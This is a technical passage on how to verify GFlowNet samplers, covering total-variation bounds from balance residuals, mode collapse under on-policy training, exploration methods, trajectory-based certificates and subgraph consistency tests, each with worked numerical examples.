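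Theorem 1 can't serve as a check on a real sampler by itself, because it assumes a known surplus in an otherwise balanced network, and a real network has errors everywhere. Hu and colleagues therefore describe it as a sensitivity result rather than a general bound based on the loss. Even for a single fault, da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's quantities are infeasible to compute for most realistic problems, and they propose a separate test that compares probabilities within small sets of theories.

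### A limit on every residual

Lei and colleagues allow errors everywhere, provided that none is large. Their Theorem 3.5 states that if the trajectory balance residual is between −c and c on every trajectory, then

$$\text{TV}\le 1-e^{-2c}$$

If c is 0.05, the two sides of the balance equation differ by at most about 5% on any trajectory, and the total variation distance is at most 0.095.

The proof is short. Let Z be the sampler's estimate of the total flow and Z\* the true sum of the scores. Write P<sub>F</sub>(τ) for the product of the forward probabilities along a trajectory τ, and P<sub>B</sub>(τ | x) for the product of the backward probabilities from its theory x. The assumption about the residuals means that

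$$e^{-c}\le\frac{Z\,P_F(\tau)}{R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x)}\le e^{c}$$

for every trajectory. Summed over all trajectories, the numerators give Z and the denominators give Z\*, so Z is at most e<sup>c</sup>Z\*. Replacing Z by this upper limit in the left-hand inequality gives

$$P_F(\tau)\ \ge\ e^{-2c}\,\frac{R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x)}{Z^*}$$

Summing over the trajectories that lead to x gives P(x) ≥ e<sup>−2c</sup>π(x). The sampler's distribution therefore overlaps with the target by at least e<sup>−2c</sup>. The total variation distance is one minus this overlap, so it is at most 1 − e<sup>−2c</sup>.

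One factor of e<sup>−c</sup> comes from the trajectory's residual and the other from the possible error in Z. If Z were known to be exact, the second factor would be unnecessary and the limit for c = 0.05 would fall to 0.049.

The inequality P(x) ≥ e<sup>−2c</sup>π(x) is more useful for safety than the bound on TV that follows from it. A sampler can have a TV of 0.05 and still never draw a theory whose posterior probability is 5%. But if every residual is within 0.05 of zero, the sampler must draw every theory, however improbable, at least 90% as often as it should.

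For residuals on single steps or states, the guarantee weakens with the length L of the longest trajectory:

$$\text{TV}\le 1-e^{-2Lc}$$

With c = 0.05 and L = 20, this allows a TV of 0.865, which is almost no guarantee. Step residuals add up along a trajectory, so twenty residuals of 0.05 can total 1. Every step's residual would have to be within 0.0025 of zero to restore the limit of 0.095. Step residuals of 0.05 allow a TV above 0.9999 for the previous section's 120-bit sequences, which are built one bit at a time.

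These limits assume that all the errors are in the same direction. In practice some of them cancel, and adding up the step residuals along each trajectory shows how much. The sums are trajectory balance residuals, with the estimated flow at the empty state in place of Z, so the bound without L applies to them.

Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, also derives a bound that gets looser as trajectories get longer. The bound on the expected squared error of the flow along a trajectory contains a factor (1 + γ)<sup>L</sup>, where γ is a positive constant. Yu assumes that flows and step probabilities stay above some minimum and gives no value for γ, so the bound can't be compared numerically with 0.865.

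### A sharper version of the same guarantee

In the running example, the largest residual is 0.288, so the bound from Lei and colleagues is 1 − e<sup>−0.576</sup>, or about 0.44. The true TV is 0.1, so the bound holds but is more than four times the true value.

A theorem about probability distributions in general does better. *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (2023) compares two distributions through the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. If H is the difference between the highest and lowest values of this logarithm, then, with TV defined as here,

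$$\text{TV}\le\tanh\frac{H}{4}$$

A theory's ratio is an average of the ratios for the trajectories that lead to it, so it lies within their range. H is therefore at most the difference between the highest and lowest trajectory residuals. If all residuals lie between −c and c, H is at most 2c, and TV is at most tanh(c/2). For c = 0.05, the limit on TV is 0.025, about a quarter of the earlier limit. Over twenty steps, residuals of up to 0.05 per step can add up to c = 1, for which the limit is 0.46 instead of 0.865.

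No better limit is possible from c alone. Suppose there are only two theories, and the sampler draws one with probability 0.5125 instead of the correct 0.4875. With a correct Z, the residuals are 0.05 and −0.05, and TV is exactly 0.025.

In the running example, the residuals range from −0.288 to 0.154. The largest residual in absolute value gives a limit of 0.143 on the sampling error. The range gives a limit of 0.110, which is close to the true error.

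Using the range also removes the effect of a wrong Z, which shifts every residual by the same amount. In the previous section, the sampler's only mistake was to estimate Z at 20. Its largest residual is log 2, so the bound based on that residual allows a TV of up to 0.75. The range of its residuals is zero, which correctly implies a TV of zero.

All these limits require knowing the highest and lowest residuals over every possible trajectory, which is infeasible for large problems. Lei and colleagues therefore also derive a probabilistic certificate from sampled trajectories, some of which must come from the target distribution.

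### From the average loss to the error

Engineers usually measure an average of squared residuals, and a low average can include some large values. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues proved a bound that starts from this average. It uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL is the average logarithm of the ratio P(x)/Q(x) over theories drawn from P. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is infinite if a theory has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. Swapping P and Q usually changes the value, so Hu and colleagues add the values for both orders to get the symmetric KL divergence. In the running example, the two values are 0.0216 and 0.0226, and their sum is 0.044.

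The theorem compares two ways to draw a trajectory. One is to run the sampler forward. The other is to draw a theory from the estimator's posterior and take it apart with the backward policy. In a perfect sampler, both give every trajectory the same probability. Let c<sub>ν</sub> be the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities, and let ν(τ) be the share of that sum that comes from trajectory τ. The distribution ν is thus concentrated where the sampler and its target disagree. Finally, let μ be the distribution of the trajectories on which engineers measure the residuals, and ℓ the mean squared residual under μ. Then

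$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi)+\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P)\ \le\ c_\nu\sqrt{\kappa\,\ell},\qquad \kappa=\max_\tau\frac{\nu(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}$$

(Hu and colleagues define the loss as half the mean squared residual, so their formula has an extra factor of 2 under the root. For infinitely many trajectories, the maximum becomes a supremum.)

The coverage factor κ measures how severely the measurements undersample the places where the disagreement lies. If a trajectory accounts for 10% of the disagreement but only 0.1% of the measurements, κ is at least 100. The other factor, c<sub>ν</sub>, is at most 2 for whole trajectories but can reach twice the length of the longest trajectory in the versions for single steps and states.

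The proof first replaces the distributions over theories with the two distributions over trajectories, which can only increase the KL divergence. For any trajectory, the logarithm of the ratio between its forward and backward probabilities is its residual plus a constant that comes from the error in Z. The two directions of KL add up to the sum, over all trajectories, of this logarithm times the difference between the two probabilities. The differences sum to zero, so the constant cancels, leaving the sum of the residuals weighted by the differences. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this sum by the root of the mean squared residual under ν, and κ converts the mean under ν into the measured mean under μ.

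In the running example, if engineers measure residuals on trajectories that the sampler draws, the mean squared residual is 0.0415. Theories C and D account for half the disagreement but only 30% of the draws, so κ is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. With c<sub>ν</sub> = 0.2, the bound is 0.053, not far above the true value of 0.044.

That calculation used the target itself, because both κ and c<sub>ν</sub> depend on it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that ν is infeasible to compute in practice. Replacing c<sub>ν</sub> with its maximum of 2 raises the bound in the example to 0.53, but κ would still be unknown. Combining the theorem with Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that KL is at least twice the square of TV, removes c<sub>ν</sub> and gives TV ≤ ½√(κℓ), which is 0.131 in the example.

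Poor coverage can lower the measured loss while weakening the guarantee. Suppose the same sampler is measured on a set of trajectories in which only 1% lead to C or D. The mean squared residual drops from 0.0415 to 0.0244 because most of the large residuals are missing from the average, but κ rises from 1.67 to 50, and the limit on TV rises from 0.131 to 0.55.

If no measured trajectory can lead to C or D, κ is infinite and the bound, though still true, excludes nothing. In the previous section, for example, measuring only A and B gave a loss of zero for the sampler that estimated Z at 8, although its TV was 0.15. A finite κ can also be too large for the bound to be useful. TV never exceeds 1, so the limit ½√(κℓ) excludes nothing once κℓ reaches 4.

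An average over a few thousand sampled trajectories may differ from ℓ, the exact mean under μ, especially if rare trajectories have very large residuals. Hu and colleagues also extend the theorem to samplers whose training has stalled at a nonzero loss, but that version still contains the coverage factor.

The table applies all of these results to the running example, where the true TV is 0.1.

| Source of the bound | What it requires | Upper limit on TV |
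|---|---|---|
| da Silva and colleagues | The surplus (3.33), where it enters, and the target probabilities there | 0.20 |
| Lei and colleagues | The largest residual (0.288) | 0.44 |
| *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* | The largest residual (0.288) | 0.143 |
| The same theorem | The range of the residuals (0.442) | 0.110 |
| Hu and colleagues, converted to TV | The mean squared residual (0.0415) and the coverage factor (1.67) | 0.131 |

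The order would be different for other samplers. One extreme residual on a trajectory that hardly matters makes a bound based on the largest residual useless, and a gap in coverage does the same to a bound based on the average.

### A nearly correct sampler with a huge residual

Small residuals on every trajectory limit the sampling error, but residuals can be large even when the sampling error is small. Lei and colleagues show this with a large regular tree in which every theory has a score of 1 except one, whose score is a tiny ε. They start with a sampler that fits these scores perfectly, then raise the exceptional theory's score to 1, which gives the sampler one more mode to learn.

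If the tree has g<sup>h</sup> theories, the sampler's TV from the new target is about 1/g<sup>h</sup>, because only one theory's probability is seriously wrong. The residual on the trajectory to that theory is log ε, so its loss is (log ε)<sup>2</sup>, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. With two children per state and twenty steps, there are 1,048,576 theories. The loss on the affected trajectory is then 191 for ε = 10<sup>−6</sup> and 763 for ε = 10<sup>−12</sup>, but TV is less than one in a million in both cases.

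Lei and colleagues prove that when some scores increase, TV is at most the increases' share of the new total. The largest loss depends instead on the largest proportional increase in any one theory's score. Retraining a separate likelihood estimator can change scores in this way. If retraining corrects the score of D in the running example from 1 to 4, a sampler that matched the old scores perfectly now has a residual of −1.39 on D and zero on the other theories. The increase of 3 is 23% of the new total of 13, so TV is at most 0.23, and its actual value is 0.21.

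A large residual therefore doesn't prove that the sampler is badly wrong overall. In the large tree, it correctly identifies a local fault in the sampler, which draws one theory about a million times too rarely when ε is 10<sup>−6</sup>. But a neglected theory with a posterior probability of one in a million barely affects an average prediction unless it predicts something extreme.

Very large losses also disrupt training, because a single trajectory can determine most of an update. One remedy is to add some extra flow to both sides of the balance equation, like the small constant δ in the previous section. Lei and colleagues calculate what this does to the guarantee. If Δ is the extra flow added over all trajectories, and the modified residuals are all within c, then

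$$\text{TV}\le\left(1-e^{-2c}\right)\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{Z^*}\right)$$

An extra flow of 0.01 per trajectory raises the limit by only 1% in the tree above. But if a million trajectories share a total score of only 10, the extra flow adds up to 10,000, and the limit for c = 0.05 is about 95, which is too high to exclude anything.

In their training runs, Lei and colleagues found that one trajectory often dominated the loss of a whole batch, generally more often on harder tasks. The largest spikes occurred on the four-dimensional grid with 16 positions per side. On a grid with 32 positions per side, samplers trained with trajectory balance or flow matching had smaller spikes because they rarely drew trajectories from different clusters of high-scoring states, so the large residuals seldom appeared. These samplers were still inaccurate, with an estimated TV of 0.94 at the end of training.

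## Theories the sampler never visits

On-policy measurement, the simplest way to measure residuals, draws trajectories from the sampler and calculates the residual on each one. It includes a trajectory only as often as the sampler draws it, so it gives the least information about the theories that the sampler draws least often. The sampler could build these theories, and they may score well, but training has made it unlikely to build them or has never reached them. In the extreme case, which GFlowNet researchers call mode collapse, the sampler draws from one or a few modes and leaves out the rest of the posterior.

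### A missing branch in numbers

Suppose the sampler in the running example takes the branch {C, D} with probability one in a million. Its second step is correct, and it estimates Z at 6 instead of 10.

| Theory | Estimator's posterior | Sampler | Forward side | Backward side | Residual | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.667 | 3.999996 | 4 | −0.000001 | 10<sup>−12</sup> |
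| B | 0.2 | 0.333 | 1.999998 | 2 | −0.000001 | 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| C | 0.3 | 7.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 4.5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 3 | −13.4 | 180 |
| D | 0.1 | 2.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 | −13.4 | 180 |

The sampler has lost theories that hold 40% of the posterior, so TV is 0.4. But only one draw in a million has a large residual, so the on-policy average of the squared residual is 180 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, or 0.00018. The much better sampler in the previous section, with a TV of 0.1, had an average of 0.0415, about 230 times as high.

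In practice, the measured average would usually be lower still. Ten thousand draws have a chance of about 1% of reaching {C, D} at all. The other 99% of the time, the measured average is about 10<sup>−12</sup>. If one draw does reach the branch, the average jumps to 0.018, still less than half the average for the better sampler. The large individual residual would be a clear warning, but someone who looked only at the average would miss it. (The bound from Hu and colleagues still holds, but its coverage factor is about 500,000 here, so it excludes nothing.)

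### How the estimate of Z absorbs the missing flow

If the sampler estimated Z correctly at 10, the forward side for A would be 6.67 and the backward side 4. The residual would be 0.51 on almost every draw, so anyone who knew the true Z could detect the missing branch without visiting it. But the sampler has to learn Z, usually from the same trajectories as everything else.

For given policies, the average squared residual is lowest when log Z equals the average of log(R(x)P<sub>B</sub>(τ | x)/P<sub>F</sub>(τ)) over the training trajectories. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and Variational Inference*, show that training updates log Z as a running average of this quantity. Let Q(τ) be the probability of obtaining trajectory τ by drawing a theory from the estimator's posterior and taking it apart with the backward policy. On-policy training then moves log Z towards

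$$\log Z=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_F}\left[\log\frac{R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x)}{P_F(\tau)}\right]=\log Z^*-\text{KL}(P_F\,\|\,Q)$$

In the example, the ratio inside the logarithm is 4 divided by 2/3 for A and 2 divided by 1/3 for B, so it is 6 for both. The KL divergence is log(10/6), and the formula gives log 10 − log(10/6) = log 6. Z has settled at the total score of the theories the sampler visits. The missing 4 units no longer appear in any equation the on-policy check is likely to test.

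Since KL is never negative, a Z learned this way settles at or below the true sum, apart from sampling noise. Repeating the training can therefore expose a sampler's errors. If one run settles at 6 and another at 10, the first sampler must have an error, and missing theories are a likely cause. Two runs that both settle at 6 may still have missed the same branch.

On-policy training also does little to recover the branch. Whitammer and colleagues prove that, for the forward policy, the average gradient of the on-policy loss is twice the gradient of KL(P<sub>F</sub> ‖ Q). This KL averages over the sampler's own draws, so its value in the example, 0.51, would be almost the same if the branch's probability were one in a trillion. The same change would raise KL(Q ‖ P<sub>F</sub>), which averages over the target, from 4.9 to 10.4, but on-policy training doesn't minimize that KL. Although the error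 is larger here than for the undertrained sampler that took this branch 25% of the time, the gradient pushing the first step towards {C, D} is about 10,000 times weaker.

Whitammer and colleagues measured the effect on causal graphs with three to five variables, few enough to compute the target exactly. They trained samplers with the same trajectory balance loss, either on the sampler's own trajectories (on-policy) or on trajectories drawn in a more exploratory way (off-policy). They then compared each sampler with the target by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. With five variables, the divergence was 0.277 for on-policy training and 0.0005 for off-policy training.

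Even a simple problem can cause this failure. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) uses a chain of 100 states, where the sampler either stops at each state or moves to the next. The first and last states have scores of 101, and all the others have scores of 1. A correct sampler stops at the first state 34% of the time. A sampler that fits the first 99 states perfectly but never reaches the last one would stop at the first state 51% of the time and estimate Z at 199 instead of 300. Its residuals on its own trajectories would still be almost zero. In the paper's experiment, on-policy training took about 190,000 trajectories to reach the last state.

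### One cluster out of sixteen

Lei and colleagues trained samplers on a four-dimensional grid with 32 positions per side, or about a million in total. The high scores lie in 16 equal clusters, one at each corner. They then drew 100,000 samples from each trained sampler and added up the absolute differences between the observed frequencies and the target probabilities. This sum, the L1 error, is twice the total variation distance (TV), so it ranges from 0 to 2.

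| Training loss | Total L1 error |
|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 1.875 |
| Flow matching | 1.875 |
| Detailed balance | 0.674 |

The L1 error of 1.875 is what one would expect from a sampler that has found exactly one cluster. Such a sampler puts all its probability on a region that holds only 1/16 of the target's probability, so the two distributions overlap by 1/16. Their total variation distance is therefore 15/16, and the L1 error is twice that, or 1.875. Finding two clusters would give 1.75. This is an inference from the error value, but Lei and colleagues also report that both methods typically concentrated on a single mode on this grid. All five training runs with each loss gave the same value to three decimal places.

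Detailed balance found all the clusters, and its L1 error was close to the lowest this test could measure. The clusters contain about 65,000 positions, so 100,000 draws give most positions only one or two samples each. Even a perfect sampler would have an L1 error of about 0.6 by chance alone, according to a calculation from the published scores. Lei and colleagues suggest that detailed balance did well because it has more quantities to learn, which slows the policy down and leaves more time for exploration. On an RNA design task, however, it discovered fewer modes than trajectory balance.

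These two samplers had smaller loss spikes than those on an easier grid, where the loss could jump when a sampler first reached a new cluster. If the two collapsed samplers fitted their one cluster well, the formula above implies they estimated Z at about a sixteenth of its true value.

### Reaching the missing theories

Off-policy trajectories can expose a missing branch and provide the training data to repair it. The easiest way to get them is to add the occasional random steps described earlier. If 1% of first steps in the running example are random, about 50 of 10,000 draws visit {C, D}, because half of the random steps lead there. The average squared residual then rises from 0.00018 to 0.9.

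Random steps work here because the sampler is only one step away from the missing theories. They help far less when reaching a theory takes many steps that the sampler avoids, as with the 120-bit sequences earlier. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of GFlowNets* that the expected number of draws needed to reach a mode grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps on the way to it. Larger batches hardly help, because every trajectory in a batch comes from the same policy.

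A replay buffer stores past trajectories and reuses them in later training. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of Using a Replay Buffer* (Vemgal, Lau and Precup, 2023) compared buffers on a small grid and on a molecule design task. Replaying the highest-scoring trajectories helped the sampler find modes faster on both. On the molecule task, replaying stored trajectories at random was almost the same as having no buffer. A buffer can replay a mode only after the sampler has reached it. If a single draw reaches C, the buffer can include its residual of −13.4 in every later batch instead of once in a million draws.

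Other methods train a second sampler to explore. The one that Malek and colleagues propose has its own score for each trajectory:

$$R_{\text{aux}}=R+\lambda L$$

Here L is the main sampler's squared residual, and λ is a weight that scales it to the range of the scores. With λ = 0.01 in the missing-branch example, the weighted residual adds 1.8 to the scores of C and D and almost nothing to those of A and B. A correctly trained auxiliary sampler would therefore enter {C, D} 56% of the time. The main sampler trains on both samplers' trajectories, and as its residuals shrink, the amounts added to the scores shrink too.

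The group tested this by having the sampler look for balanced strings of brackets, written as bits with 0 for opening and 1 for closing. With 48 bits, 16,000 draws from the on-policy sampler included 54 different balanced strings, compared with 7,553 for the sampler with an auxiliary. With 24 bits, however, the on-policy sampler found about twice as many as the sampler with an auxiliary. On causal graphs with 5 to 13 variables, Malek and colleagues report a clear advantage from nine variables up, but most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

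This method requires a second, auxiliary network and a loss that is large on trajectories where the main sampler is wrong. The auxiliary network must also find those trajectories, because computing the loss on a trajectory requires having it first. The auxiliary network starts with no more information about the missing theories than the main sampler has.

Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, criticize such methods for sending the explorer back to theories that the main sampler already handles well. Their alternative, Divergent Trajectory Balance, gives the explorer a balance condition of its own. If P(x) is the probability that the main sampler draws theory x, the condition is

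$$Z_E\,P_F^E(\tau)=\begin{cases}R(x)^{\beta}\,P_B^E(\tau\mid x) & \text{if } Z\,P(x)<\alpha R(x)\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The letter E marks the explorer's own total flow and policies. The threshold α determines which theories count as neglected. With α = 0.2, these are the theories that receive less than a fifth of the flow implied by their scores. The exponent β can flatten the scores to make exploration easier.

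In the missing-branch example, A and B receive their full scores and C and D receive almost nothing. With β = 1, a correct explorer therefore draws only C and D, in the ratio 3 to 1, and its total flow is 4. The main sampler trains on both sets of trajectories, with weights proportional to the two total flows, so C and D together get 40% of the weight. Once the main sampler is correct, no neglected theories remain and the explorer's total flow falls to zero.

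Applying the threshold requires P(x), a sum over every trajectory to x. Dall'Antonia and colleagues estimate it from a single trajectory drawn with the backward policy. This estimate can be inaccurate when many trajectories lead to the same theory. In a search for antimicrobial peptides, their method found about ten times as many distinct high-scoring sequences as earlier exploration methods.

They also prove that if both samplers have collapsed onto the same theories and α is below 1, the average gradient pushes the explorer away from those theories. But the gradient is proportional to the rate at which the explorer's probability of leaving can change, and for a standard neural network policy, that rate is tiny when the probability is tiny. The explorer is therefore likely to be most useful if it starts before both samplers have collapsed.

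Younis and colleagues train a population of samplers instead. A classifier divides each theory's score among them, each sampler learns its own share, and the final system chooses among the samplers in proportion to their estimates of Z. If one sampler learned {A, B} with a Z of 6 and another learned {C, D} with a Z of 4, using the first for 60% of draws would reproduce the estimator's posterior exactly. The system misses a theory only if every sampler that should cover it does. In a genome design task with 1,024 optimal solutions, the best version with 64 samplers found 39% of them. Sixty-four independent samplers found 31%, and 64 copies that shared their updates found 20%. On a grid with a few tiny, distant modes, adding more samplers didn't help any of the methods.

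Someone who already knows a good theory can take it apart with the backward policy, which gives a trajectory that leads to it, however unlikely the sampler is to draw that trajectory. In the example, anyone who suspects that C is a serious candidate can find the residual of −13.4 with one such trajectory. This test needs a list of theories from outside the sampler, which could come from the scientific literature, a human expert or a different search method, and it doesn't reveal modes that the list also omits.

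Lei and colleagues use backward trajectories for half of each training batch in their own method, Stable GFlowNets, which had the lowest L1 error on the large grid, 0.663. However, they drew the starting positions from the exact target distribution, so the method never had to find the clusters without help.

### A certificate from two sets of trajectories

Backward trajectories also make it possible to limit TV without checking every trajectory. Lei and colleagues take m trajectories from the target distribution Q and n from the sampler, all drawn independently. If every residual in both sets is between −c and c, their Theorem 3.6 gives, with confidence 1 − 2α,

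$$\text{TV}\le e^{2c}-1+\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{m}+\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

(This α is a chance of error and has nothing to do with the threshold above.)

For the proof, we call a trajectory bad if its residual lies outside these limits. Let ε be the total probability of bad trajectories under the target, and η their total probability under the sampler. The chance that m draws from the target include no bad trajectory is (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−εm</sup>. If ε were greater than log(1/α)/m, this chance would be below α. So if m draws include no bad trajectory, ε is at most log(1/α)/m with confidence 1 − α. The same argument for the n draws from the sampler shows that η is at most log(1/α)/n, and both bounds hold together with confidence at least 1 − 2α.

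Every trajectory that is not bad satisfies

$$e^{-c}\le\frac{Z\,P_F(\tau)}{Z^*\,Q(\tau)}\le e^{c}$$

Multiplying the left-hand inequality by Q(τ) and summing over these trajectories gives Z/Z\* ≥ e<sup>−c</sup>(1 − ε), because their total probability under the sampler is at most 1. The estimate of Z therefore can't be far below the true total, which rules out the absorption described above. Putting this limit into the right-hand inequality gives

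$$\frac{P_F(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}\le\frac{e^{2c}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

TV between the two distributions over trajectories is the sum of P<sub>F</sub>(τ) − Q(τ) over all trajectories that the sampler draws too often. The bad ones contribute at most η. The others have a total target probability of at most 1 − ε, so they contribute at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)\left(\frac{e^{2c}}{1-\varepsilon}-1\right)=e^{2c}-1+\varepsilon$$

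Adding η gives a limit of e<sup>2c</sup> − 1 + ε + η. The total variation distance over theories can't exceed the distance over trajectories, because grouping trajectories by the theory they reach can only cancel differences.

With c = 0.05, 1,000 trajectories of each kind and 90% confidence, which makes α 0.05, the first term of the limit is e<sup>0.1</sup> − 1, or 0.105. The other two terms are each log(20)/1,000, or 0.003. The sum is 0.111, so TV is at most about 0.11, however many theories there are.

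Almost all of this limit comes from c, so drawing more trajectories would barely lower it. The value of c also has to be at least the size of the largest residual in either set. If any residual exceeds 0.35 in size, the limit rises above 1 and excludes nothing. For the sampler in the previous section whose largest residual is 0.288, the limit would be about 0.78, although the true TV is 0.1.

The sampler's own draws can't replace draws from the target, because they limit only η. In the missing-branch example, η is one in a million but ε is 0.4. A thousand of the sampler's own trajectories would almost certainly all have residuals of −0.000001. Among trajectories from the target, 40% lead to C or D, so ten such draws would all miss the branch only 0.6% of the time. But even with 1,000 target draws, the certificate can't rule out a missing mode with 0.3% of the posterior.

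Drawing from the target is the task the sampler is trained for. Lei and colleagues could do it on trees and grids because they knew the exact target there. In a large problem, a long MCMC run might serve as a substitute, but it can also miss distant modes, and then the certificate's assumption fails.

For their RNA task, which has 268 million possible sequences, Lei and colleagues instead kept a list of the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences found so far. They drew from this list in proportion to the scores, took each sequence apart with the backward policy, and compared the results with the sampler's trajectories that ended on the list. This gives a certificate of the same form, but only for the proportions within the list. If the list held only A and B, the sampler that has lost {C, D} would pass with a limit of about 0.006, although its overall TV is 0.4.

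Lei and colleagues extend the result to the whole space under two conditions. The listed theories must hold nearly all of the total score, and the estimate of Z must match the sum of their scores. The sampler in the example meets the second condition, because its estimate is 6 and the scores of A and B add up to 6. It fails the first, but nobody could discover that without knowing that C and D exist and have high scores.

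## Measuring the sampler's distribution without the balance loss

The forward policy alone determines how often a sampler draws each theory, so engineers can compare the sampler with the estimator's posterior without a balance equation or an estimate of Z. They can do this exactly on small problems. On large ones, they have to estimate the sampler's probabilities, compare only a few theories, or compare only a summary of the output, and each of these can hide errors.

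### Exact probabilities on small problems

The exact method pushes one unit of probability through the construction. Let u(s) be the probability that the sampler passes through state s. It is 1 for the empty theory, and for every other state

$$u(s')=\sum_{s}u(s)\,P_F(s'\mid s)$$

where the sum covers all states one step before s′. For a finished theory x, u(x) is the probability P(x) of drawing it. This is dynamic programming, which calculates each state's value once and reuses it for every trajectory through that state. The cost is proportional to the number of states plus the number of possible steps, as Whitammer and colleagues note. They used this method on causal graphs with up to five variables to obtain the divergences of 0.277 and 0.0005 described earlier.

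The method soon requires too much computation, because seven variables already allow 1.1 billion graphs. Finding the probability of a single theory requires less, because only the states on the way to it matter. A graph with ten arrows has 1,024 such states, one for each subset of its arrows, compared with 3,628,800 trajectories. But the number of subsets doubles with each added arrow, so a graph with 40 arrows has about a trillion.

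Once both distributions are known, the total variation distance (TV) summarizes the difference between them. Some papers instead report the average absolute difference per theory, but *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (2024) points out that this average looks tiny whenever there are many theories. For the 29,281 graphs of five variables, it can't exceed 0.00007, even if the two distributions have no graph in common.

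Exact enumeration measures the entire difference between the sampler's distribution and the estimator's posterior, but a training method that works with five variables may still fail with twenty.

### Estimating the probability of one theory

For larger theories, the backward policy gives an estimate of P(x). Engineers take x apart K times, which gives K trajectories that lead to it, and average a ratio over them. Da Silva, de Souza and Mesquita (2024), in *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets*, use this formula:

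$$P(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_B(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{P_F(\tau)}{P_B(\tau\mid x)}\right]\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{P_F(\tau_i)}{P_B(\tau_i\mid x)}$$

Dividing by the backward probability corrects for how often the backward policy picks each trajectory. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, for any backward policy that gives every trajectory to x a positive probability. Its variance is

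$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\sum_{\tau\to x}\frac{P_F(\tau)^2}{P_B(\tau\mid x)}-P(x)^2\right)$$

The variance depends on how well the two policies match. In the fertilizer and rain example, one correct sampler reaches "both" through fertilizer with probability 0.5 and through rain with probability 0.1. Its own backward policy has probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6, so the ratio is 0.6 on either route, and a single trajectory gives the exact answer. With a backward policy of 1/2 and 1/2, the ratio is 1 through fertilizer and 0.2 through rain, so the estimate is correct only on average.

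With many possible orders, the mismatch can make the estimate useless. Suppose a sampler draws a certain ten-arrow graph 1% of the time and always adds its arrows in the same order. A uniform backward policy picks that order with probability 1 in 3,628,800. An average over 1,000 backward trajectories is then zero 99.97% of the time, and otherwise it is at least 36, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Someone who relied on this estimate would almost always conclude, wrongly, that the sampler almost never draws this theory.

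The ratio also equals R(x)/Z times the exponential of the trajectory's residual, where Z is the sampler's own estimate of the normalizing constant. All the noise therefore comes from differences in residual among trajectories that end at the same theory. The estimate becomes less precise as the sampler's balance worsens, so it is least precise for the samplers that most need checking.

Engineers who have P(x) for a list of theories can check whether it rises with the score. Whitammer and colleagues calculated the correlation between log P(x) and log R(x) on molecules held out from training. The correlation is 1 for a perfect sampler, but it can also be 1 for a wrong one. For example, it would be 1 if a sampler drew A, B, C and D in proportion to their squared scores, with probabilities of 0.533, 0.133, 0.3 and 0.033, although TV would be 0.13. Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Towards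 Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, make a similar objection to rank correlation, which checks only the order.

The slope of the relationship should also be 1, so a different slope indicates this kind of error. Shen and colleagues cite an early molecule sampler with a slope of 0.58, which means that a molecule with a hundredth of another's score comes up about a fourteenth as often. Neither the slope nor the correlation can reveal a missing mode if the list contains nothing from it.

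### Flow consistency in subgraphs

Da Silva and colleagues, whose bounds for a surplus flow appeared earlier, propose a test called flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS). It has four steps:

1. Draw a small set S of β different theories.
2. Divide the sampler's probability for each theory in S by their total, so that the probabilities within S add up to 1. Do the same with the scores.
3. Calculate TV between the two results.
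4. Repeat with many sets and take the average.

If P(S) and R(S) are the totals over the set,

$$\text{FCS}=\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\frac{1}{2}\sum_{x\in S}\left|\frac{P(x)}{P(S)}-\frac{R(x)}{R(S)}\right|\right]$$

The undertrained sampler, which chooses the branch {A, B} with probability 0.75 instead of 0.6, draws A with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.1875. Normalized within the pair {A, C}, these probabilities are 0.727 and 0.273. The scores of 4 and 3 normalize to 0.571 and 0.429, so TV on this pair is 0.156. TV is zero on {A, B} and {C, D} because the sampler's second step is correct. The average is 0.092 over all six pairs and 0.133 over sets of three theories. For the only set of four, it is the full TV, 0.15.

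Dividing by the totals removes Z, so a wrong estimate of Z can't hide an error in the sampler. If every pair of theories has a positive chance of selection, an FCS of zero means the sampler is correct, because the ratio between any two theories' probabilities must then equal the ratio between their scores.

Da Silva and colleagues compared FCS with TV on two tasks where they could calculate both. The rank correlation was 0.99 for generating sets and 0.90 for generating sequences, and FCS was up to three orders of magnitude faster to compute. This is good evidence that FCS can rank samplers on such tasks, but a rank correlation doesn't show how large TV is for a given FCS.

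Their theorem on the size of the difference doesn't settle that either. For N theories, and sets selected with probability proportional to P(S), it states that

$$\left|\text{TV}-\text{FCS}\right|\le\frac{N}{2\beta}\max_{S}\left|P(S)-\pi(S)\right|$$

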